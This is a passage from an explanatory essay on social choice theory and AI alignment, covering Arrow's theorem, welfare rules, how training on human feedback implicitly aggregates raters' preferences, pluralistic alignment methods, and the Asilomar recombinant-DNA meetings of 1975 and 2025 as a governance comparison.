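Measuring the intensity of preferences is not enough, because Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains if a rule can use each person's utilities but can't compare them between people. Arrow himself held "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". That seems too strong, because nurses compare patients every day, and a heart attack is clearly worse for one patient than a sprained wrist is for another. But it is much harder to say whether the engineer's dread of new attacks on her bank is stronger than the developer's hopes for his business.

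A designer could avoid the comparison by rescaling each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Open release would then win, with a total of 2 against about 1.8 for licensed release and 1 for no release. This method is less neutral than it looks because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The teacher may care only mildly, while the engineer could lose her job.

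### The sum, the worst-off rule and the Nash product

A welfare function gives each option a score for society as a whole, much as a utility function does for one person. Korinek and Balwit describe two of them. One is the sum. The other, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the person who would be worst off. A third, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's utilities together. The three rules give different winners for the same three people:

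| Rule | Open release | Licensed release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **31** | 22 | 16 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| Nash product | 200 | **324** | 150 |

With the sum, the developer's large gain from open release outweighs the engineer's loss. With the worst-off rule, the developer's gain doesn't matter. The product falls in between because doubling anyone's utility has the same effect on it, so raising the engineer's utility from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising the developer's from 10 to 20.

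Another advantage of the product is that licensed release still wins if the engineer multiplies her numbers by ten, because every option's product grows tenfold. Under the worst-off rule, as under the sum, such a change can alter the ranking. With her new numbers, the lowest utilities are 10 for open release, 9 for licensed release and 5 for no release, so open release moves from last to first.

But the product depends on where each person's scale starts. If the engineer adds 10 to all her numbers, open release wins with a product of 2,200, but the order of the sums stays the same. In bargaining theory, zero is what people get if they fail to agree, so the choice of that fallback can determine the outcome. If the fallback is no release, the engineer loses from either kind of release and will refuse both. If the fallback is open release, the developer and the teacher will refuse to give it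 up.

*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes a family of rules for combining people's value systems, with one adjustable number. At one end, the rule minimises the total distance between the collective result and everyone's own values. At the other, it minimises the distance for the person whose values are furthest from the result. The paper recommends the first for a city budget in which a representative share of residents took part, and the second for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter enormously to a few people. Setting the number between these ends means deciding how much a minority's dissatisfaction should count.

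### Which rule people endorse

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which of these rules ordinary people find most reasonable. They asked American adults on Mechanical Turk to imagine advising a health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives or make medical visits cheaper. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

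In one scenario, a proposal would cut the price of a medical visit by $1 for the first of three groups and by $101 for each of the other two. Another proposal would cut it by $51 for every group. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios from the values 1, 51 and 101. The sum and the product led to different choices in only 162 of them, and the main test drew on these. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts in which the proposal with the largest sum had the largest area, three-dimensional blocks in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume, or both.

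Participants favoured the product. With no charts, 54% of answers matched it, 17% matched the sum, and the rest went to a proposal that neither rule supports. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. The highest figure came from people who saw only the area charts, which should have nudged them towards the sum. The product also did better than the worst-off rule and better than a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty.

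The charts made a large difference. In scenarios where the sum and the product supported the same proposal, only 42% of people without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many of them may have struggled with the numbers. The result with charts is more convincing, but it applies to an easier problem than the release of a model. All the benefits in a scenario were in the same unit, such as dollars or days, so participants never had to compare an engineer's fear with a developer's hopes. They were also judging a compromise between strangers, and a resident who stood to save $101 might have favored the sum more than they did.

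Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to helping only the worst off. Together, the studies suggest that people want both a large total and a tolerable result for everyone, which is roughly what the product rewards. The choice of rule may also matter less often than the philosophical argument suggests. When the researchers applied the sum and the product to existing collections of moral judgements, the two rules disagreed in 15% of cases in one collection but in about 1% or fewer in two others.

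Even a large majority for the product wouldn't show that it is the right rule, because counting the participants who favour each rule is already a way of combining people's views. That method gives no extra weight to those who would lose most.

### Three choices before the counting starts

In 2020 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that anyone who builds society's views into an AI system first has to make three choices:

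1. Whose views count?
2. How does the designer measure them?
3. How does the designer combine them?

None of these questions has a purely technical answer. For the release of a model, the people whose views count might be the company's customers, the citizens of its home country or everyone the model's misuse could hurt. Children and future generations have a stake in the result but can't fill in a survey. Measurement matters because someone may give one answer when asked what she wants for herself and another when asked what rule everyone should follow. The three people above can get any of the three options, depending on how the designer combines their numbers.

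Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) build on this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They say that developers often turn to public preferences in the hope of avoiding moral disputes. They argue that this moves the moral questions elsewhere, often to places where they are harder to see, such as inside a trained model.

The main example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child who is still alive, but it is also in the public domain and is an important record of the war. In the simplified version, removing the post has one consideration in its favour, the protection of children, and keeping it has two, public access and historical value. A system that requires at least two favourable considerations may only keep the post. A system that treats any unfavourable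 consideration as a veto may neither keep nor remove it. The two systems agree on all the facts and on which considerations matter, but they reach different answers.

If a company let the public vote on the photograph, each voter would still have to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, and the company would have to decide how much weight to give each voter. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions openly, let people challenge them and remain willing to revise them. They don't conclude that companies should stop asking the public.

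Moving a moral question can still be an improvement. If a company's engineers decide about the photograph privately, an angry user can't tell whether they ignored its history or thought the child's dignity mattered more. If the company publishes who voted and how it counted the votes, the user at least knows what to dispute. The danger is that a company will present the result as simply what people want, even though it chose who voted and how to count the votes.

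### Acting only on what nearly everyone accepts

Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete and satisfactory ranking of everything society might face. They fall back on the parts of the ranking that people agree on. For instance, everyone might prefer A to B and A to C, but disagree about B and C. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. On their account, a system is socially aligned as long as it never acts against the rankings that exist.

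In the release example, the three groups don't agree on how to rank any pair of options. But suppose there is a fourth option, publishing the model without testing it for dangerous abilities. The enthusiasts, the cautious and the egalitarians may all think an open release after testing is better. The partial ordering then supports testing the model before publishing it, which could prevent the worst mistake even if the groups still disagree about the other options.

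Rights work in a similar way, according to Korinek and Balwit. For example, European law gives you the right to see the data a company holds about you, which forbids the company certain choices but leaves it free to make many others.

Complete agreement is rare, so they suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough. A few people may reject the view that saving lives is good, but that shouldn't stop an AI system from acting on it. The lower standard has a technical problem that they don't discuss. Suppose one option ranks above another if at least 90% of people prefer it. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must prefer A to C, but that share may fall short of the 90% standard. With ten options and ten equal groups, the rankings can even form a cycle, in which nine of the ten groups prefer each option to the next and the last option to the first. Raising the standard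 makes cycles less likely, but it also leaves more pairs unranked.

More seriously, the ordering may leave options unranked where people most need a ranking, because agreement shrinks as Korinek and Balwit's spheres widen from the group to the world. If each person has a 99% chance of preferring A to B, independently of everyone else, ten people will all prefer A about 90% of the time, a hundred people about 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. Requiring only 90% agreement removes this arithmetical problem, but larger groups usually also contain more kinds of people, so a town might agree to license a model for its hospitals when a whole country could not.

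Korinek and Balwit distinguish two reasons why a pair of options may have no agreed ranking. People may agree that the choice belongs to the operator, as with the design of an ordinary product, or they may be in conflict, so that whatever the operator does will be contentious. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance, which has to establish a collective preference where none exists.

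Some default still applies while people disagree. If the company may release nothing until they agree, the egalitarians get their first choice, but if it may do as it likes, the enthusiasts may get theirs. A partial ordering is therefore a good safeguard against choices that almost everyone would reject, but it can't justify the default for everything else.

### Why one person can settle the matter

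None of this makes individuals models of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when experimenters asked people about pairs of options, their preferences often formed cycles. In 1954 May, who had proved the theorem about majority rule, explained this by comparing a person's criteria to voters. Suppose the dieter judges her lunch by its taste, its fibre and how long it keeps her full:

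| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Soup | Omelette | Bran |
| Keeps her full | Omelette | Bran | Soup |
| Fibre | Bran | Soup | Omelette |

If she prefers whichever of two meals does better on most criteria, she will prefer soup to an omelette, an omelette to bran, and bran to soup. The three groups' rankings of the release options follow the same pattern.

But she can notice the cycle, decide that taste matters most today and eat the soup. She has felt both the pleasure of a good meal and the discomfort of being hungry at four o'clock, so she can weigh them against each other. Even if she tosses a coin, nobody else has grounds to complain, because fibre has no interests that she could harm by ignoring it. If she regrets the soup, she can have bran tomorrow.

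The public has no one in her position. Suppose parliament chooses licensed release for the model. The enthusiasts and the egalitarians, two thirds of the public, would have preferred open release. If parliament had chosen open release instead, a different two thirds would have preferred no release. An AI system that knew every citizen's ranking perfectly would face the same problem.

Collective decisions are harder because somebody has to choose between people's claims, and nobody has the authority to do this merely by knowing her own mind. The dieter has authority over her lunch because it is hers. A parliament or a company has to get its authority from a procedure that the losers have reason to accept, and Arrow's theorem guarantees that the procedure will violate some reasonable condition they can point to.

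## How training on human feedback settles disagreement

When a company trains a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers, its raters disagree about which answers are better, but it ends up with one chatbot for everybody. Like a parliament, the company needs an aggregation rule to combine conflicting judgements, though it may not realise that it has chosen one. RLHF involves no debate or formal vote, and its aggregation rule is implicit in the mathematics.

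### From comparisons to a chatbot

1. A rater compares two answers to one request, both written by a model that can already hold a conversation. The record contains the request, the winning answer and the losing answer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that answer y beats answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

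P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.85 points gives 70%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' choices as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores two points more than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores two points less.

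In the third step, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result, where λ is the size of the penalty:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ)

Training on human feedback loses information about disagreement because the record of a comparison doesn't include who made it. If 70% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 30% firmly prefer the other, the data look the same as if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked the first answer 70% of the time. In both cases, the reward model scores the first answer 0.85 points higher.

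The third step can turn a majority into near-unanimity. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained chatbot gives the majority's answer 70% of the time when λ is 1 and 99% of the time when λ is 0.2. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting anything, which discards the minority's 30% even earlier.

Pooling people's judgements this way makes sense when there is a right answer. If some raters misremember the safe dose of paracetamol, a large sample helps to cancel out their mistakes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the statistical method assumes people are imperfect observers of a common truth. That assumption may not hold when two residents disagree about the hospital queue, because both may have all the facts.

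### The voting rule in the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every other option it beats on each ballot. Their proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

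Suppose a cancer patient asks a chatbot about her outlook. Answer A gives the survival rate at once, answer B asks whether she wants to know it, and answer C tells her to speak to her doctor. Of the raters, 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who choose the answer in each row over the answer in each column:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
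|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins with 1.4 to A's 1.2, although a majority prefers A to B. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but raters chose B over A only 40% of the time.

No other scores fit the data better, even though this looks like a mistake. The formula can't reproduce all three results at once, so the best fit matches the total of each answer's win rates. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82%, which adds up to 140%, the same as the real figures of 40% and 100%. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted total, so the answer with the highest total must also have the highest score.

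B is a sensible choice here because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the attraction of a Borda count is that it favours answers many people find acceptable over answers that please a narrow majority. They also report the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. If a chatbot always gives inoffensive, middle-of-the-road answers, its loss function may be part of the reason.

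The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%, even though no rater has changed their mind about either. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. In a chatbot's training, the irrelevant alternatives are whatever other answers the starting model happened to write. Suppose the model writes A, B, C and a clumsy paraphrase of A, which every rater places just below the original. A then wins, because beating the paraphrase every time raises its total to 2.2, while B's total rises only to 1.8.

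Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises especially naturally with language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. But a developer who uses it has to define "close", and two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have very different meanings.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of those who favour A falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall below A's 1.2 and A would win. Raters who see only a few random pairs would find this hard to organise, but a campaign group whose members all rate answers about its cause might manage it.

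### When everyone agrees and the fit does not

The cancer example breaks a second rule, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the result should match it. Here the majority's pairwise preferences give the ranking A, B, C, but the fitted reward model gives B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues also found a failure that a Borda count doesn't have. A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text and can't set each answer's score independently. In their simplified version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all answers. They proved that fitting these weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate the Pareto condition, so the reward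 model may give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

The proof uses six invented answers with two unnamed features, which one could call detail and warmth. Most raters like detail and like warmth even more. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Three of the answers differ a lot, and each has a near-copy. The near-copy of the least detailed answer is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than the original. Everyone prefers it to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

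Detail alone explains how both groups rank the three main answers, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives almost no weight to warmth. It gives detail a positive weight because most raters like it, and the slightly less detailed twin ranks below the original. The majority and the minority made the same choice for different reasons, and the pooled weights reflect neither group's reasons.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review An and Du published in February 2026, lists the Bradley-Terry loss as satisfying the Pareto condition. This is true if every answer can have its own score, so it doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' result. But a chatbot's developer is in the situation Ge and colleagues studied, where answers can't all be scored independently, and Halpern and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the Pareto failure to more complicated reward models.

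Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the answer with the most victories among those the reward model can put there. It never places an answer above one that everybody prefers, and it puts A first in the cancer example. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another method that meets both requirements and also puts first any answer that beats every other by majority vote.

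The drawback is that the 40% get the answer they like least. Ge and colleagues' rule also lacks a property called separability, so when two groups of raters each produce the same ranking, combining the groups can produce a different one. Ge and colleagues present their work as theory and don't claim that their rule trains better chatbots. Real raters are rarely unanimous, and nobody has shown how often a commercial reward model contradicts them when they are.

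### How much welfare training can lose

Even a perfect voting rule would lack information about how much each choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American teenagers apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. After training on customers' comparisons of its answers, the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most customers avoid reading a dull paragraph, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

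For example, suppose 20% of the students are poor. An answer that mentions the grant is worth 1 to each poor student and 0 to each of the others, while an answer that leaves it out is worth 0 to each poor student and 0.2 to each of the others. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, 0.20 against 0.16. But if students choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability of 5, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 41% of comparisons.

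In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In the grant example, the ratio for a method that leaves the grant out is 0.20/0.16, or 1.25.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula using their own utilities, and that everyone has the same reliability, β. They also assume unlimited comparisons. For large β, their bounds are roughly as follows:

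| Method | Chatbot may change freely | Chatbot must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |

The unlimited case arises when the developer's choice of one answer for comparison depends on the other. In this analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that doesn't train a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

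With β at 5, the exact lower limit for any method is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. With β at 1, the limit is 1.08 and the guarantee could be as high as 92%. A higher β means more reliable raters, and the guarantee gets worse because their choices reveal less about how much they care. Less reliable raters make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes show how strong their preferences are. A perfectly reliable rater makes the same choice however much she cares.

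These are worst cases, and no one has measured a loss close to these in a real chatbot. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements are equally large and equally random for all answers. That condition could hold for spelling or clarity, but it doesn't hold for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to one group and very little to another.

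Nash learning from human feedback, which does best in the table, compares answers head to head instead of scoring them. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. If one answer beats all the others, everyone gets that answer, so the cancer patient gets A. If the answers form a cycle, as the three ways of releasing a model did, it spreads its choice across them, and in that example it would give each a one-third chance.

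The guarantee for Nash learning depends heavily on the assumption about raters' mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters like A only slightly more than B, and the other 40% hate A. If the 60% often pick B by accident, as the formula predicts, B wins. If they choose carefully and always pick A, Nash learning gives everyone A.

More information from each rater would help more than a cleverer formula. Halpern and colleagues report several results in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and what each type wants, given some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. A developer could then maximise the average, protect the worst-off or follow any other welfare function. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel. Their June survey treats training on feedback as a series of separate choices: what to ask, how to combine the answers, how to extend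 the result to new requests and how hard to train on it. A bad choice at one stage can undo a good one at the stage before.

### Starting from the effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) starts instead with what a system does to the people it affects. Suppose the hospital's triage system chooses between two patients at a time, and residents care about two features, years of life gained and waiting time saved. Wojtowicz and colleagues define the system's impact as the average gain in each feature compared with tossing a coin. To calculate a resident's welfare, they multiply each gain by the weight she gives that feature and add the results.

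The example has two settings of the triage system and two residents. The first resident gives years of life a weight of 1 and waiting a weight of 0. The second gives years of life a weight of 0.1 and waiting a weight of 1.

| | Years gained | Waiting saved | First resident | Second resident | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting P | 5 | −1 | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Setting Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

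Setting P has the larger sum, but it leaves the second resident worse off than a coin toss would. If the city requires that nobody be worse off than that, it has to choose Q. These options would be difficult to see in a reward model's millions of parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the achievable impacts form a simple convex shape, and that maximising welfare means finding the point on it furthest in one direction. A designer can then add limits on harm to individuals or groups, including the rule that protects whoever is worst off, and see how much they reduce total welfare.

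Some rules for combining feedback give people no reason to lie about their preferences. One is to hold a separate vote on each case the system will face and ignore how strongly people claim to feel. Another is to pick one participant at random and follow her preferences, which is fair only in the sense that everyone has the same chance of being chosen. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, so the developer doesn't have to let one participant decide how the hospital's system behaves.

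This assumes that the developer already knows each person's preferences and that one list of features can express them all. A resident who thinks patients have a right to equal treatment may not be able to express that as a weight on waiting time. Adding up the points also means comparing one resident's with another's, which is as contestable here as in Harsanyi's theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, but a hospital would still have to collect the preferences by name.

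### Keeping the disagreement

Other methods try to preserve differences between raters. In the cancer example, they would lead to different answers:

| Method | What patients get |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, trained hard | Mostly B |
| Majority-based rules and Nash learning | A |
| Protecting the worst-off group | B, if coming last matters most |
| Matching the spread of opinion | A in 60% of conversations and B in 40%, whoever asks |
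| Separate models for separate users | A for patients who agree with the 60%, B for the others |

The smallest change is to keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, they counted how often reward models scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison did so 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range, with each answer scored by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time, but it was slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%).

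An answer that one group of raters loves and another hates has a wide range of predicted scores, so judging answers by the bottom of that range counts against it. The predicted ranges also showed that the dataset mixed two standards, although nobody had labelled them. But this method gives something close to a veto to the raters who object most, which is useful when they object to instructions for making a weapon and much less useful when they object to a frank answer about cancer.

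Some developers instead sort raters into groups, by demographic category or by how they choose, and fit a reward model for each group. This keeps a minority's preferences visible, but someone has to define the groups and decide which model to use for whom. One option is to protect the worst-off group, which would stop the college chatbot from dropping the Pell Grant. But this rule also gives great power to small groups with strong feelings. If one patient in a hundred found any statistic unbearable, it might keep statistics from the other ninety-nine. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

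In 2025, Halpern and some of the same colleagues proposed fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' actual split on each pair of answers, which avoids dividing the raters into groups. The developer can show users several answers, or pick one of the models at random for each conversation. Random choice keeps the chatbot from giving everyone the same few ideas for a short story, but it ignores what the individual user prefers. If 60% of raters want to hear a survival rate at once, a patient who dreads hearing hers would still be told at once in 60% of conversations, and users who agree with the majority would not get the answer they prefer in 40% of theirs.

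Separate models avoid this by learning what each user wants. Nobody has enough data to train a model from scratch for every user, so these methods use a handful of each person's choices to estimate a few numbers that describe them, then use those numbers to adjust a shared model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest argument for this approach. If half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, any single policy gives an average utility of one half, however the developer combines their preferences, while giving each user the answer they value raises the average to one.

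Their own method learns one system that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, which can overlap, rather than a separate model for every user. It gives every group the same welfare guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is an ideal case because one person's choice doesn't affect what anyone else drinks.

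### Two kinds of question in one dataset

The coffee result doesn't apply to the hospital queue, because all the patients share one queue. A triage system could match the spread of opinion by applying "sickest first" to a random 60% of decisions and "longest wait first" to the rest, but then two patients in the same condition could get different priority because of which rule came up. Tossing a coin between patients with equal claims can be fair, but this coin toss would decide whether a patient's claim depends on sickness or waiting time.

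For personal decisions, separate models or group-based ones seem best, within limits that protect other people. If the chatbot knows nothing about a user, it can ask, as answer B does. In the cancer example, the Borda count picked B only because C was among the options. A developer who recognised the question as personal could choose B without a vote.

A collective decision needs one result, so pooling is unavoidable. The most suitable methods are those whose rule people can inspect before they see who wins. Ge and colleagues' conditions help because residents could reasonably insist that a rule never override a unanimous preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues' limits on harm also help because they let a city limit how badly a rule may treat any resident. The choice between a Borda count and majority rule isn't neutral, since a Borda count suits a city that wants a compromise most people can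 live with, while majority rule suits one that thinks 60% should get their way.

An and Du's review mainly adds a list of 18 open problems, six of which concern alignment. These include certifying that a trained system follows the rule its developer intended, protecting minorities without personalising everything, and choosing the principles in an AI system's constitution when a society disagrees about them. The first is difficult because accurate predictions are not enough. In experiments that An and Du cite, neural networks learned to predict the winners under a voting rule very accurately, but often broke the principles that define the rule when the votes were unlike those in training.

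Ordinary RLHF applies the same loss to personal and collective questions. A rater may compare two answers of different lengths, then two ways of breaking bad news, then two replies to someone who wants help deceiving a city council, and the reward model combines all three comparisons in the same way. Better aggregation rules can't separate the personal questions from the collective ones afterwards, because each comparison contains only a request, a winning reply and a losing reply. The developer would also have to record who made the comparison and whether that rater was choosing for herself or for everyone.

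## What decisions about biotechnology show

Governments have been separating personal from collective decisions in biotechnology for fifty years. A single technique can raise both kinds, as gene editing does by changing DNA at a chosen point. A man with sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, can have doctors take stem cells from his blood, edit them and put them back. His children won't inherit the change. If doctors instead edited an embryo (germline editing), the child would carry the change in almost every cell and could pass it on. A biologist could also edit a mosquito and release it into the wild.

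The five questions for telling personal from collective decisions give these answers:

| Question | Editing a patient's blood cells | Editing an embryo | Releasing an engineered mosquito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the effects? | The patient | The child, and perhaps the child's descendants | Everyone who lives where the mosquitoes spread |
| Have they consented? | Yes | The parents have, but the child can't | Some have, but others may object |
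| Can the outcome differ? | Yes, from patient to patient | Yes, from family to family, at least at first | No, neighbours share the same mosquitoes |
| Can anyone opt out? | Yes, until treatment starts | The parents can, but the child can't | Only by moving away |
| Can it be reversed? | Not easily | Not for the child | Perhaps not, if the mosquitoes breed |

Having the sickle-cell treatment is a personal decision, even though the treatment is hard to undo. Whether a health service should pay for it is a collective decision, because one such treatment has a list price of over £1 million and the money could help other patients.

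Editing embryos is a harder case than the table suggests. Parents already shape their children's genes by choosing each other, and the child has no say. Editing adds the risk of a mistake that the child would carry for life and might pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The parents had agreed, but a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a 2015 meeting where invited scientists, bioethicists and lawyers discussed how to approach human germline editing. These experts had no authority to stop a scientist from ignoring them.

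### Asilomar and the scientists' rules

That 2015 meeting was modelled on one held forty years earlier. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a younger biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. By 1974 several laboratories could make this kind of combined, or recombinant, DNA. A committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the two kinds of experiment that worried it most. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

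In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. The meeting had 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Berg had the final say on the guest list and wanted people who worked with recombinant DNA or knew about its dangers.

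The participants disagreed sharply. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, was the only member of the panel on animal viruses who refused to sign its lenient report, and he wrote a stricter one. A day later the panel moved towards his position. On the third evening, lawyers frightened the audience with talk of lawsuits and of the secretary of labor taking over their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning the participants argued about it section by section, voting by show of hands. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, whose own research was at stake, protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it. The following day, a committee of the National Institutes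 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, and no eating, drinking or smoking |
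| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, and cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting unexamined mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, and bacteria too weak to thrive outside |
| High | Giving a virulent human pathogen resistance to another useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

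They thought scientists should not yet do some experiments at all, such as copying toxin genes. They also wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more. Fredrickson reports that regulators did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

This was a good way to handle disagreement about facts. Lewis and his colleagues disagreed about how likely a virus was to escape and cause cancer, and experiments could eventually show who was closer to being right. In the meantime, strict rules would limit the damage if the optimists were wrong. Individual scientists could still choose what to study, and the statement made each of them responsible for increasing containment if an experiment called for it.

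People outside the laboratories had almost no part in the decision. On the third day of the conference, the participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People, whose signatories included molecular biologists. It called for public participation and a longer moratorium. The participants never formally discussed it. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that Asilomar excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

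Blue and Hogan report that Berg saw the narrow agenda as a strength, because the meeting discussed plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He was probably right that this made it succeed. A hundred and fifty people are unlikely to settle in four days whether humans should redesign living things, but they can agree to stop pipetting viruses by mouth. People go wrong when they treat an answer to the narrow question as permission for everything else. For example, proof that a modified plant won't escape doesn't address a resident's objection to a company owning it.

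### What the anniversary added

The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar brought more criticism. In a *Science* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scholar Ben Hurlbut argued that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, suggested that Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns around the world seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

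In February 2025 a new meeting at Asilomar tried to include more people than the 1975 meeting had. About 300 participants from 25 countries attended, including artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations. They produced 27 documents called "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of those attending. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these entreaties with the 1975 scientists' promise to restrain themselves, which the NIH could turn into rules. The entreaties asked other people to act, and signing one was not a commitment to do anything.

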